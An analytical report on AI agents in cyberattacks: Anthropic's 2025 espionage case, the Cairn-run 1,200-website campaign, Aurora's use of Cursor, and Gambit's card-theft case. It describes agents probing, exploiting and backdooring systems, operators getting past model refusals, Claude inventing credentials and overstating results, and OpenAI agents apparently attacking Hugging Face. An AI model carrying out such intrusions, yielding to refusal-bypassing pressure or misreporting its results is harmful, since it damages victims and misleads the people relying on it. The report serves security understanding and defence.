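# AI agents in cyberattacks: the October 2026 warnings and the cases behind them

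## The October 2026 reports and what an AI agent does in a cyberattack

A cyberattack is an attempt to get into a computer system without permission, usually to steal from it, spy on it or hold it to ransom. Attackers have used software to speed up this work for decades, and in 2025 and 2026 some handed long stretches of it to AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools and reading the results. On successive days in October 2026, the business magazine Fortune and the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive reported that agents were changing how often attacks happen and who can carry them out.

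On 21 October, *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reported in Fortune that new models were helping hackers carry out more attacks, including large and sophisticated ones. Its opening example was a hacker who, from 25 September, used AI agents to target more than 1,200 websites and breached about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere and the engine manufacturer Cummins. Reuters had reported the campaign first, in a story that appears in Claims Journal as *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026). A breach is unauthorised access to a system and does not always lead to data theft. Reuters could not establish how much data, if any, was taken from these companies.

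Fortune's summary line for the article describes hackers as turning into "AI agent babysitters". The phrase is in quotation marks but has no attribution, so it is unclear from the line whether an expert or an editor chose it. It also fits the opening example poorly, because a babysitter stays and watches, while the hacker in Forlini's account had nothing more to do after giving the agents their task.

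A day later, Cybersecurity Dive published *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026). It reported a warning from CrowdStrike, a company that sells security software and tracks hacking groups, that hackers with little skill will probably pose a far greater threat within 12 months. CrowdStrike based its report on four threat actors, meaning people or groups behind malicious activity. Two used elaborate software to run their agents. The other two used something much simpler but still got into "numerous organizations". CrowdStrike concluded that the main limit on such a campaign is the money to pay for AI use, more than the difficulty of the engineering. This supports its forecast, because hackers would need less engineering skill to carry out an attack.

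Either claim could be true without the other. Skilled groups alone could account for a rise in attacks, and unskilled hackers could become more capable while the total stayed flat. Both claims rest more on judgement than on counts. The statement in Fortune that autonomous attacks are becoming more common comes from Jessica Ji, a senior research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The 12-month forecast comes from a company that sells more when customers worry about attackers.

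### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* describes agents as software systems that work on their own to complete tasks that people direct. A model can do this because of its harness, the software around it that gives it tools, memory and instructions and keeps it working towards a goal.

An AI agent works in a cycle. The harness gives the model a goal and a list of available tools. The model writes a request to use one of them, for instance to open a web page or run a program. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model uses it to choose the next step. This continues until the agent reaches the goal, the money runs out or somebody stops it. The cycle is not specific to hacking, and Claude Code, a product of the AI company Anthropic that programmers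 use for ordinary software work, runs the same way.

Each turn of the cycle costs money because developers charge for a model by the token, the unit of text it reads or writes. An agent's failed attempts therefore add to the bill. Researchers estimated that the tokens for the 1,200-website campaign cost about $5,000, or roughly $50 for each successful breach. That estimate excludes the hacker's time and the cost of servers. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineering professor at the University of Illinois, told Forlini that agents can run day and night at a fraction of what human attackers cost, and that this changes the economics of cyberattacks.

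An attacker's choice of model affects both the price and the chance of getting caught. People can use a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, only through its developer's service, so the developer can watch for abuse and cut off accounts. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, such as those of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, and run it on their own machines. Frank Teruel, chief operating officer of the security company Arkose Labs, said in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) that leading developers can place filters in front of dangerous capabilities, but nobody can add a filter to copies already downloaded. Ji told Forlini that attackers can get similar capability from open models, which may be harder to set up but cost less. Forlini quotes both sides of the dispute over whether such models help attackers more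 than defenders.

Ji attributed the rise in autonomous attacks to two improvements in the tools over the past year or so. First, AI companies have made their models better at programming, which makes up much of security work. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its set-up that lets someone do what they should not be able to do, and finding one often means reading a lot of code carefully. Ji described a "dramatic increase" in the models' ability to do such tasks. The second reason is that models can now operate other software instead of only producing text.

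The two improvements depend on each other. A model that understands code but cannot run anything can only give advice for a person to carry out. If it can run tools but reads the results poorly, it is hardly better than the automatic scanners attackers have had for years. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives a similar explanation, listing general intelligence, the ability to act in a loop with little human input, and access to tools. It adds that the company's evaluations had shown models' cyber capabilities doubling in six months. Neither Ji nor Anthropic tried to say how much each factor contributed.

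### The stages of an intrusion

Most intrusions pass through the same few stages, and agents have not changed their order. Sabin (2026) argues in *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation* that agents can overwhelm the internet's defences by running through existing hacking methods at speed, without needing new ones.

An attack begins with the choice of a target. People have most often made this choice themselves because it depends on their goal, such as spying on a particular ministry or stealing from any shop that handles card payments. An agent can still find out which organisations fit a description and what systems they run. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, human operators picked the targets before the AI became involved.

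The attacker then looks for weaknesses by working out which machines a company exposes to the internet, what software they run and whether any of it has a known or unknown flaw. Scanning programs automated part of this work long before language models existed. An agent can also interpret a scan, notice that one forgotten server looks out of place and decide to spend the next hour on it. Anthropic wrote that Claude inspected its targets' systems and spotted the most valuable databases in a fraction of the time a team of human hackers would have needed. A person's only part in this stage may be to read the agent's summary.

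An attacker usually gets in with a working password or an exploit, which is code or a method that uses a vulnerability. Exploits often fail at first, and a human attacker may need hours to find out why. In a ransomware case known as JadePuffer, which the security company Sysdig uncovered, an agent rewrote its exploit code in 31 seconds and carried on, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026). Ofonagoro (2026), in *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*, reported Google's warning that hackers also use agents to harvest login details and to automate stages of an attack with less human direction. A person may still decide whether to go ahead at this step, since it is where the attacker moves from studying the target to breaking in.

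Attackers who rely on a single entry point may lose access when the owner repairs the flaw or changes the password. They therefore try to keep their access by taking over accounts with wider powers and by leaving a backdoor, a hidden way to return. Agents can do this as part of the same run. Some attackers have their agents stop there for the time being. The group behind the 1,200-website campaign seems to have wanted lasting access to online shops to make money from it later.

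The last stage is taking data or money, where the agent's and the person's roles differ most. A language model is good at copying and sorting files, but turning them into income may require someone to sell card numbers, negotiate with a victim or move cryptocurrency, and a mistake at that point can make the earlier work useless. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, told Axios that the bitcoin address in the JadePuffer case may have been hallucinated, meaning that the model made up a plausible but false one. If so, the attacker would not have received any ransom the victim paid. Crystal Morin of Sysdig nevertheless thought that someone "with no ransomware skills whatsoever" could repeat the operation, and she may also be right, since breaking in and getting paid take different skills.

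### How much a person still does

The phrase "AI-powered attack" covers both AI-assisted and agentic attacks, which are very different. Richard Werner wrote in an August 2026 TechRadar opinion piece, *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, that for years the phrase had mostly meant a person using AI to write better phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords) or to scan for flaws faster. That is an AI-assisted attack, in which people use AI for part of the work, such as writing code or messages, but run the attack themselves. In an agentic attack, AI agents choose steps and carry them out against the target. CrowdStrike made the same distinction between groups that use AI to create tools and campaigns in which agents "make decisions and execute commands".

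CTV News' *AI isn't the biggest cybersecurity problem* argues that the most widespread threats still come from people using AI tools rather than from AI acting alone. Agentic attacks also vary a good deal, so a four-level scale is more useful than a yes-or-no label.

| Level | What the person does | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted | Carries out the attack | Writes code or messages, answers questions | A phishing email from a chatbot |
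| Directed | Decides each main step as the attack unfolds | Carries out steps against the target | The "vibe hacking" cases that Anthropic reported in summer 2025 |
| Supervised | Picks the target and reviews the work at a few points | Chooses and carries out most steps | The espionage campaign of 2025 |
| Delegated | Sets a target and a goal, then leaves | Does the rest | The 1,200-website campaign of 2026 |

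The level describes a campaign, not a piece of software. The hacker behind the 1,200 websites used Cairn, an open-source program for coordinating agents. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026), written for the security company NorForge, explains that a person gives Cairn a target and an objective and can add hints while the agents work. An operator can therefore use the same program to supervise the agents, by continuing to add hints, or to delegate the work, by leaving them to run alone.

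Outsiders can put a campaign too high on the scale because they tend to see the agents' work and miss the person's. NorForge watched control panels that hackers had left open on the internet, and those panels recorded what the agents did. But one typical task started from online shops that a person or another program had already checked for visitor numbers and a working checkout. Reuters wrote that the hacker "did almost none of the work", which seems fair for the break-ins but less so for the preparation.

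In October 2026, Poireault (2026) reported in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* that researchers at the security company Symantec had found an agent designed to run a full attack without human intervention. That design puts it at the delegated end, but how well such an agent performs against a real target is a separate question.

Some incidents don't fit on the scale because nobody ordered an attack. PBS reports that hundreds of agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, worked together to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said the agents acted in "unexpected" ways.

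### The espionage campaign of 2025

Security specialists expected agentic attacks before they had a large one to study. Fortune's *Cybersecurity pros are preparing for a new adversary* (February 2025) reported that experts ranked agents among the year's biggest threats and expected AI to go from assisting criminals to working actively alongside them. It also said that the earlier wave of AI-enabled hacking may not have been as bad as some had feared.

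Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service in mid-September of that year and published its findings on 13 November. It reported that a group had used Claude Code against roughly thirty targets around the world, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had breached them "in a small number of cases". Anthropic judged "with high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention.

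The human operators first chose the targets and built an attack framework that used Claude Code to carry out the work. They also got past Claude's training against harmful tasks. Claude then surveyed each target and reported back, researched vulnerabilities, wrote exploit code and gathered usernames and passwords. The framework used these logins to extract a large amount of private data, which Claude sorted by its intelligence value. Finally, Claude documented the stolen logins and the systems it had analysed so that the framework could plan the next stage. The operators stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per hacking campaign, and Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work. Over ten days the company banned the accounts it identified, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate and worked with the authorities.

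One reason to be careful with this account is that it comes from a single company. Smith (2025), in *Anthropic says it ‘disrupted’ what it calls ‘the first documented case’*, covered the story for Fortune the next day, attributing the claims to Anthropic without independent confirmation. Anthropic's announcement names no victims, gives no exact number of successes and provides no evidence for the link to China. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since the announcement recommends AI for defence and describes Claude as crucial to it. But that interest also gave the company a reason not to admit that spies had used its product to break into companies and government agencies.

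The 80–90% figure is the hardest part to interpret, because Anthropic did not explain in its announcement what it is a percentage of. In any count of actions, an agent that sends several requests a second will account for most of the total. Choosing the thirty targets and designing the framework would add little to such a count, though the campaign could not have happened without them. Measured in hours of skilled labour, the human share might be much larger. Anthropic also corrected the request rate within a day. It had first written that the AI made thousands of requests per second, and changed this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second", a much lower rate.

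The strongest evidence against full autonomy came from Anthropic, which reported that Claude sometimes made up login details or presented publicly available information as a secret it had extracted. Somebody therefore had to check Claude's reports or risk acting on false ones. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Smith's article took the company to mean that such attacks were "likely a pipe dream, at least for now", which is a stronger claim than any in the announcement. Eleven months later Snorre Fagerland, the NorForge researcher who found the 1,200-website campaign, told Reuters that commercially available agents could carry out complex intrusions from start to finish without human intervention.

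## One hacker and 1,200 websites: the Cairn campaign

Nearly everything outsiders know about the 1,200-website campaign comes from web pages that the hacker left open. Cairn, the open-source program that coordinated the agents, has a web-based control panel where the operator sets tasks and follows their progress. Snorre Fagerland found panels that anyone could open without a password, and he watched agents break into websites for about two weeks before publishing his findings on 19 October 2026. He works for NorForge, a Norwegian-led security company according to *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag* (Colliander, 2026), an article for the Swedish news site Realtid. NorForge markets AI security, so it stands to gain from alarm about AI agents, but Reuters was able to look at the same panels.

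### How Fagerland found the panels

In September, another company, Gambit Security, reported a series of card thefts and named Cairn among the tools it had found on the thieves' server. That report led Fagerland to look for the web interfaces of such tools, which he knew people often leave unprotected. He used commercial search engines that index internet-connected machines. Most of the interfaces he found required a login, but Cairn's panels were among the least protected. He found a handful at first, then more as operators brought new ones online.

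Some of the panels were empty and some looked like demonstrations. Others belonged to penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems and report weaknesses. Fagerland set these aside and judged that more than 20 of the rest were probably malicious. He could be wrong about an individual panel, since a tester's agents behave much like a thief's. But a tester is unlikely to have permission to attack hundreds of unrelated shops in several countries.

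The panels kept old tasks and their results, so Fagerland could reconstruct attacks from before he began his search around 2 October. In *ИИ-агенты атаковали 1200 сайтов в четырёх странах и взломали более 100 компаний*, written for the Russian security news site SecurityLab, Antipov (2026) adds that the records held hundreds of passwords, keys and other secrets. One task revealed full access to the server where an attacker stored stolen data. The panels also appeared to let any visitor interfere with the agents, but the researchers chose not to test this.

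NorForge named no victims in its report. According to Satter (2026), in *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars*, Reuters received the report before publication, independently reviewed the hacker's Cairn activity and identified the victims. NorForge and Reuters then worked together to notify companies, while NorForge tried to get the panels taken offline. Some were still running during the investigation because removing them depended on the hosting providers.

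The Reuters check makes this case better supported than Anthropic's account of the 2025 espionage campaign, for which only Anthropic had the records. The check is still only partial, because Fagerland and Reuters both read the agents' own logs and could both have counted any success that an agent wrongly recorded.

### How Cairn works

Cairn can work on any problem that has a starting point and a defined solution, so Fagerland considered it not entirely accurate to call it an engine for automated penetration testing, as some people do. Each task in Cairn is a project with a starting point, called the "origin", and a success condition, called the "goal". In an attack, the origin might be the address of an online shop and the goal might be control of the server behind it.

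The agents get from the origin to the goal through cycles of "facts" and "intents". A fact is something an agent has discovered, and an intent is what it has decided to do next. Agents post their facts on a "blackboard", a record that every agent on the project can read. A person can also post hints there, which the agents can use in the same way as facts. Cairn draws the project as a graph that branches out from the origin, with many branches stopping at dead ends. On one graph that Fagerland published, a branch reached the goal when the agents planted a backdoor on the site of a major US online retailer.

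The shared board probably matters most on long projects. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a day of probing a website produces a lot of text. An agent given a list of established facts can continue the work without reading everything that came before. Several agents can also try different approaches at the same time and learn from each other's findings.

Satter describes one attack that followed this pattern. The agents began with a big company's main public application and found no weakness in it. They then searched digital records for other systems connected with the company and found a control panel that was open to the internet. They noticed a subtle flaw in how it handled data and, after hours of trial and error, reported that they had tricked the server into running their commands. In Cairn's terms, the failure at the main application was a fact,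 the search for connected systems was an intent, and the discovery of the control panel was a new fact that led to the next intent.

Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, said this was not "script kiddie stuff", meaning the work of unskilled hackers who run other people's tools. A conventional scanner would have found no known flaw in the main application and moved on to the next company. Satter wrote only that the agents "reported" the last step, so the example is stronger evidence of their persistence than of their success.

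### The Chinese-speaking group and the other users

Fagerland grouped much of the malicious activity into a handful of clusters, based on details their panels shared. The most active cluster used Chinese and had 14 panels with more than 1,100 projects. Its targets were mostly in the US, Japan and Australia, and a typical task also listed Canada. The operator's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long (perhaps 60 words of English) and sketched the preferred ways of breaking in.

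Satter attributes all this to one Chinese-speaking hacker. Fagerland's report uses both "group" and "actor", and nothing published so far establishes how many people were behind the cluster. One person could have run all 14 panels, since the agents did the attacking, but several people could also have shared the instructions and the list of targets. The language of the instructions reveals little about where the writers live or who they work for.

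All the malicious panels appeared to belong to people who wanted money. Fagerland saw no obvious activity by states, although he assumed state hackers would know how to secure a panel. One of the other hackers stole a large collection of credit card data, and another tried to get agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange. *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026), in the trade publication SecurityWeek, identifies at least three threat actors who used Cairn for lasting access and financial theft.

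Cairn's author, known online as le1xia0, acknowledged a message from Reuters but did not immediately answer its questions. In a post on X, the author called Cairn an innovative design for coordinating agents and said it "was not designed for hacking attacks". Fagerland's description of Cairn as a general problem-solving engine supports this. Still, Satter calls the platform popular with hackers, and legitimate penetration testers also used it, so breaking into systems had become a common use of Cairn whatever its author intended. The author has little power to stop this, because anyone with a copy of the open-source program can keep running it.

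### How much the agents did alone

Fagerland told Reuters he had assumed that hackers' agents would need at least some supervision, and that this was obviously no longer true. The evidence supports him for individual break-ins, in which the agents received a short instruction, worked for hours and chose what to try next after each failure.

The preparation, however, required somebody to choose criteria for the targets. The pre-checked shops in the typical task had traffic of 200,000 to 1.5 million, presumably visits a month, and a browser-automation program had tested their checkouts. The lower limit excludes shops with few customers to steal from, and the upper limit may have been meant to avoid the largest retailers, which can afford better security. A working checkout suggests that card payments pass through the site.

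Fagerland inferred from such tasks that the group used "extensive automation in its task feeding pipeline". A program apparently collected suitable shops, checked them and passed them to Cairn, so nobody had to pick each site by hand. This could be ordinary software of a kind that predates AI agents. Before the attacks, someone had to build it or at least tell an AI system what to build. That work probably had a large effect on whether a successful break-in would be worth anything.

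The operator may also have had to work during the campaign. New panels kept appearing while Fagerland was searching, and he could link many of them to the same threat actors. A person or a script had to rent the servers, install Cairn on them and pay for the models. Turning access into money would take more work, which Fagerland believed the Chinese-speaking group had left for later.

Forlini wrote that the campaign required "no additional work" from the hacker once the agents had started. Antipov claimed only that the agents did not need a person's constant participation, which fits the published evidence better. Cairn lets a person add hints to a running project, so counting the hints in the 1,100 projects would be a good way to choose between the two claims. If almost none of the projects contained hints, Forlini's claim would be nearly true for the break-ins.

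### What "breached" meant

The figure of more than 100 breaches seems to come mainly from projects in which the agents recorded that they had reached their goal. This calls for some caution because language models sometimes make up results, as Claude did in the 2025 espionage campaign.

Some of the evidence does not depend on the agents' own reports. NorForge found a working backdoor on the website of a large parts supplier. Its automated check of the secrets in the exposed panels classed 11% as valid. Others may also have been real, because owners may have changed some of the passwords by then and an automated tool can test only certain kinds of keys. But the hundreds of recorded secrets clearly did not all give access to a company.

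SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said that the hack had hit a standalone site holding only product support information and that the threat had been contained. Deere said it had taken "necessary remediation actions" and had "no indication that sensitive information was accessed". Cummins said it was investigating a report of a possible attack on a website run by one of its outside vendors. Two smaller businesses acknowledged that hackers had compromised them. The other companies that Reuters contacted did not reply.

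Four companies have confirmed an incident, if Deere's statement counts as an admission. NorForge did not name the parts supplier, so it may be a fifth or one of the four. The confirmed incidents are a small part of the claimed total, but no company is known to have denied a breach, and the confirmed cases suggest that the logs are often accurate. The campaign would still be large even if the true number of breaches were well below 100.

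The replies also suggest that the agents breached peripheral websites rather than the companies' main systems. Cummins's statement refers to a vendor's website, not the company's internal network. SharkNinja's support site apparently did not sell anything, which is odd for a campaign that started from shops with a working checkout. The agents may have failed at the main shop and moved on to a connected system, as they did in the attack that Satter described. If so, some of the 100 breaches were of websites that the hacker had never asked the agents to attack and could do little with.

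Reuters could not establish how far the breaches led to data theft. Companies have reasons to play down an incident, and "no indication" of access can mean that nobody kept the records that would show it. The lack of known thefts also fits the group's apparent aim of lasting access, since taking data early could draw attention to a hacker who plans to come back.

### The $50 estimate

About 100 of the 1,200 attempts ended in a breach, a success rate of about 8%. The tokens cost $5,000, or about $4 per attempt. Successful intrusions took just under 23 hours on average, and some tasks ran for more than five days.

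These figures are estimates, since no one outside the group has seen a bill. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) explains how NorForge arrived at them. The company put the average cost of a project at about $5, including projects that failed or stopped early, and the success rate at about 10%. At that rate, one breach takes about ten projects and costs about $50. NorForge said the estimate was highly uncertain because it had no access to the agents' actual token use. It also warned that different groups had different criteria for calling a project complete.

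The choice of model adds to the uncertainty. Reuters described a mixture of DeepSeek and Claude Code. According to Antipov, the researchers inferred this from the names of the worker processes, which indicated that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was used with Claude Code. Claude Code is a harness that people can connect to other companies' models, so DeepSeek may have been the main or only model used, even though Forlini's article refers to "Claude Code models". The price would depend heavily on which model was used. If a typical project lasted 23 hours, $5 works out at about 22 cents an hour, which is much more plausible for a cheap model.

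NorForge counted 1,100 projects on 14 panels, while Satter counted 1,200 websites "as of late last week", when the campaign was still going. None of the published accounts explains the difference, but a project may cover more than one site, and Satter's total may be more recent. The breach rate is similar either way, because 100 breaches are 9% of 1,100 and 8% of 1,200. NorForge's own figure of 10% could be higher because it left out unfinished projects or because of rounding.

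More importantly, the $5,000 leaves out servers and the time spent on the target pipeline, the instructions and the panels. The table shows how the cost of a breach would change under some assumptions. Apart from the first row, the figures are invented for illustration and do not come from NorForge or Reuters.

| Assumption | Total cost | Real breaches | Cost per breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published estimate | $5,000 | 100 | $50 |
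| Half of the recorded breaches did not happen | $5,000 | 50 | $100 |
| Tokens cost three times as much | $15,000 | 100 | $150 |
| Servers and labour add $20,000 | $25,000 | 100 | $250 |
| All three together | $35,000 | 50 | $700 |

The $50 figure could therefore be too low by a factor of ten or more. Even $700 would be cheap for access to a busy online shop if the hacker can make money from it.

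### When a cheap attempt pays

An attacker who doesn't know in advance which sites can be breached also has to pay for the failed attempts. An attempt is worth making when the chance of success multiplied by the average value of a breach exceeds the cost of the attempt. If each attempt costs $4 and has an 8% chance of success, a breach has to bring in more than $50 on average.

Most of the breaches can be worthless as long as the average is high enough. If 90 of the 100 brought in nothing, the other ten would have to earn $500 each to cover the tokens. A single breach worth $5,000 would pay for the entire campaign. An attacker therefore need not be discouraged when more than nine in ten attempts fail.

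The attacker pays for preparation only once, so its cost is spread across all the breaches. A pipeline that takes $20,000 worth of work adds $200 to the cost of each breach if there are 100 breaches, but only $20 if there are 1,000. The attacker therefore has a reason to keep the pipeline running and add more targets. Preparation can also raise both *p* and *V* by leaving out sites that are hard to enter or not worth robbing.

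Varun Chandrasekaran, the engineering professor who told Forlini that agents change the economics of cyberattacks, cited the $50 figure in support. If each of the 1,200 attempts had taken 23 hours, the agents would have worked for about 27,600 hours in some three weeks, with around 55 attempts under way at any moment. One person working 40 hours a week would need about 13 years to work that many hours. A skilled person might need far fewer hours per site, but would expect to be paid much more than 22 cents for each one.

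Lower costs make smaller targets worth attacking, as well as raising the profit on attacks that hackers would have carried out anyway. Suppose a breach by a human specialist costs $2,000. A shop that would yield $300 is then safe, however weak its security, because the attacker would lose money. At $50 a breach, the same shop becomes profitable to attack, and there are many more small and medium-sized shops than large ones. On this reasoning, risk has risen most for companies that used to yield too little to be worth attacking by hand.

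The agents can also be compared with automatic scanners, which criminals have long used to test huge numbers of websites, including those of small shops, for known flaws at almost no cost. Agents add persistence: one can follow up a hint of weakness for 23 hours, which a scanner cannot do and a person would do only for a valuable target. The Cairn campaign would show a change in the economics to the extent that its 100 breaches needed such persistence. If a simple scanner could have found most of the same flaws, the agents added little except cost. The attack on the connected control panel clearly needed that persistence, but it is only one case.

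The 8% may not hold for later campaigns either. It applies to a list of shops that the group had selected, so it is weak evidence about websites in general. If several hackers work through similar lists, the weakest shops will already have been hit, some owners will have fixed their flaws, and stolen card data may sell for less as the supply grows. Cheaper models would counter these effects by reducing *c*.

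Nobody outside the group knows how much a breach is worth, and no published account reports any income. The group's carelessness may have reduced its earnings, because a backdoor has value only until the website's owner removes it. SharkNinja and Deere had already acted when the story appeared, and NorForge and Reuters were contacting others. For those websites, the $50 may have bought a few weeks of access and produced no income.

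## Card theft and extortion: two groups documented by Gambit Security

The report that led Fagerland to Cairn's panels was Gambit Security's second in a month on criminals who used AI agents. In August 2026, the Tel Aviv company described an extortion gang that used an AI coding assistant inside networks the gang had already entered. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026), published on 22 September, described a card thief whose agents also did most of the breaking in. Eyal Sela is Gambit's director of threat intelligence.

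Both investigations began with a server that the criminals had left exposed to the internet. Gambit Security (2026) announced in February that it had raised $61 million for a product that checks whether companies could recover from ransomware. Sela's advice to adopt a "resilience-first mentality" closely matches that product.

### Aurora's use of Cursor

Aurora, also spelled Aur0ra, is a Russian-speaking ransomware gang that began claiming victims in 2026. It encrypts companies' files and steals data to demand payment. Gambit found 28 chat sessions from April and May on the gang's server, between one or more of the hackers and the agent in Cursor, a coding tool that now belongs to SpaceX. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was weaker than Anthropic's best available model by the time Gambit published.

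The hackers used the agent against ten organisations and got into at least seven. Reuters read parts of the chats and identified six victims in a story that appears in Claims Journal (2026). The six included the Belgian cleaning products maker Christeyns, the German garage door manufacturer Teckentrup and the Louisiana title insurance company Bayou Title. None of the six responded to Reuters.

People chose the targets and gained the initial access to their networks. The Hacker News' *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (2026) cites the security company CloudSEK's finding that the operator always excluded Russia and other countries of the Commonwealth of Independent States. In one case it describes, the gang flooded employees with email, then phoned them posing as the IT help desk. Coker's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations*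 (2026) reports that the hackers gave Cursor's agent either a working login or an existing route into the victim's network.

The agent then looked for other machines on the network, checked what an account was allowed to do and set up remote connections. It also tried to take over more powerful accounts and to recover scrambled passwords. Some instructions gave only an objective, while others named the tool to use or told the agent to follow an earlier plan. The more specific instructions evidently came from skilled hackers.

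Most of the agent's commands failed at first. After several rounds of changes to the commands and scripts, some tasks succeeded and others produced only a report of the attempts. eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* (2026) credits the hackers with refining their instructions, but the passage that Coker quotes from Gambit does not specify who made the changes. The hackers would have had to understand what went wrong if they made the corrections themselves, but only had to wait if the agent did. The agent also refused a handful of requests as harmful or illegal, though the hackers almost always got it to continue.

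Reuters could not establish how much the agent had contributed to the break-ins, or whether every breach led to data theft and extortion. CloudSEK counted more than 20 Aurora victims but did not separate out those the gang had attacked with AI. CloudSEK's *Caught in 4K* describes how its researchers read a negotiation in which one victim agreed to pay, and traced the payment with the company TRM Labs. Aurora therefore made money from extortion, but the published accounts do not connect that payment to Cursor.

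### What a 30 to 50 percent speed-up would mean

Sela told Reuters that the agent "probably helps them get 30, 40, 50 percent faster" by letting the hackers skip manual work. He did not say whether they do 30–50% more work in the same time or finish each job in 30–50% less time. At 50%, the first would mean one and a half times as many attacks in the same period, and the second would mean twice as many.

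Suppose a gang has 100 victims a year without AI, and its success rate and working hours stay the same once it uses an agent. The table shows the new total under each reading of Sela's estimate. The last column shows the total if the agent speeds up only half of the work, because people still have to get the first login and negotiate the ransom.

| Meaning of "30 to 50 percent faster" | Agent speeds up all the work | Agent speeds up half the work |
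|---|---|---|
| 30–50% more work in the same time | 130–150 victims | 113–120 victims |
| 30–50% less time for the same work | 143–200 victims | 118–133 victims |

Sela was talking about the work the agent took over, so the last column is probably closer to Aurora's situation. The gain could be even smaller. If the gang can obtain only ten usable logins a month, working faster inside the networks would save it time without increasing the number of victims.

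His figure is an expert's judgement from reading the chats. Measuring the speed-up would require comparing similar intrusions by the same hackers with and without the agent, and counting the time they lost on failed commands. Aurora's other attacks might allow a rough comparison, if researchers could tell which ones involved no AI and how long each took. But the hackers may have used Cursor mainly for difficult networks, which would make the agent look slower than it was. A speed estimate also leaves out any task the hackers could not have done without help.

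### The card thief's three tools

The September investigation is based on the operator's staging server, which held attack tools and stolen data. The campaign had begun in July and was still running when Sela published. The operator wrote in Chinese, but Gambit did not link the campaign to any named group or country. The language, the use of Cairn and the focus on online shops all fit the group that NorForge later watched, but these similarities are not enough to show that they were the same people.

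The operator ran three open-source harnesses. Strix looked for weaknesses, Cairn broke into the targets, and Hermes coordinated the campaign and attacked some targets directly. Strix and Cairn used cheap Chinese models, while Hermes used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Sela reports that newer models had refused the operator's requests.

In the last nine days of August, Strix scanned 138 hosts and did 633 hours of work in 195 hours, so about three scans were running at any time. The operator passed some of the results to Cairn. Between 10 and 15 September, the operator launched 105 attack projects, and the agents mostly found a different path into each victim. In one project, they used a flaw in a login page to reach the site's administration panel and took control of the server. From there, they reached another machine, which hosted the company's blog.

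The human operator's share of the work is easier to see here than in the later Cairn campaign. The server held 1,951 instructions that the operator had typed across 260 Hermes sessions, an average of seven to eight per session. They were short, and most started an attack, suggested a general direction or told the agent what to do once it had access. In some, the operator asked whether a weakness was worth pursuing or tried to make sure the victim would not notice the hidden code.

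Sela describes the harnesses as working "almost entirely unattended", with only a few human prompts per target. Sela wrote only of "hundreds" of targets, but if there were 400, for example, the average would be about five prompts each. If the prompts cover the whole period since July, the operator typed roughly 25 to 40 a day, a small but regular amount of work for so many targets. The operator probably gave more attention to the companies where the agents had found something, so the average may understate the human role in the most damaging breaches.

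### How the two cases compare

On the four-level scale, Aurora's use of Cursor was "directed" because the hackers set each main task as the attack unfolded. The September campaign was "supervised" because a person reviewed scan results and decided what to do with the access, although its Cairn projects look "delegated" when taken alone.

| | Aurora and Cursor | The card thefts |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a way in | People | Agents |
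| Work after entry | Agent, task by task | Agents, with occasional instructions |
| Making money | People demanded ransoms | Agents helped install card-stealing code; any sales are unknown |
| Documented pace | At least 7 breaches in about 6 weeks | At least 27 breaches in 6 days |

By these counts, the card thief breached companies almost 28 times as fast as Aurora did with Cursor. Greater autonomy cannot explain all of that difference. A ransomware gang usually has to work its way through a company's internal network, whereas a card thief may need only the web server that handles payments. Gambit also counted companies that the agents had compromised "to varying degrees", so some of the 27 breaches may have been shallow. Still, an operator whose agents work on many targets at once can expand in a way that someone who only works faster cannot, because the number of attacks no longer depends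 mainly on how many hours the operator works.

Aurora may since have given its agents more freedom, and they appear to have carried out more of the attack. *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) reported in November that the gang had supplied stolen logins and let the agents move through victims' networks towards administrator access.

### Stolen cards, costs and damage

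The September victims included a Fortune 500 hospitality company, a major US airline, an industrial supplies distributor and an online fashion retailer. Gambit said only that the attackers had "some level of access" to these four. Claims Journal later put the number of breached companies at 25, below Gambit's minimum of 27.

At least 27 breaches from 105 projects would be a success rate of about 26%, against 8% in the later Cairn campaign. The two rates are hard to compare because Strix had already looked for weaknesses at some of the September targets, and because the operator had deleted 57 of the 105 projects, leaving Gambit with 48 to examine.

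Gambit had better evidence of theft than NorForge did, because the stolen data was on the server. It also checked live websites for malicious code. Where it had neither kind of evidence, it accepted the agents' own claims if the logs supported them, because many of the claims it could check had proved accurate. Constantin (2026) notes in *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* that her publication had not independently verified the findings.

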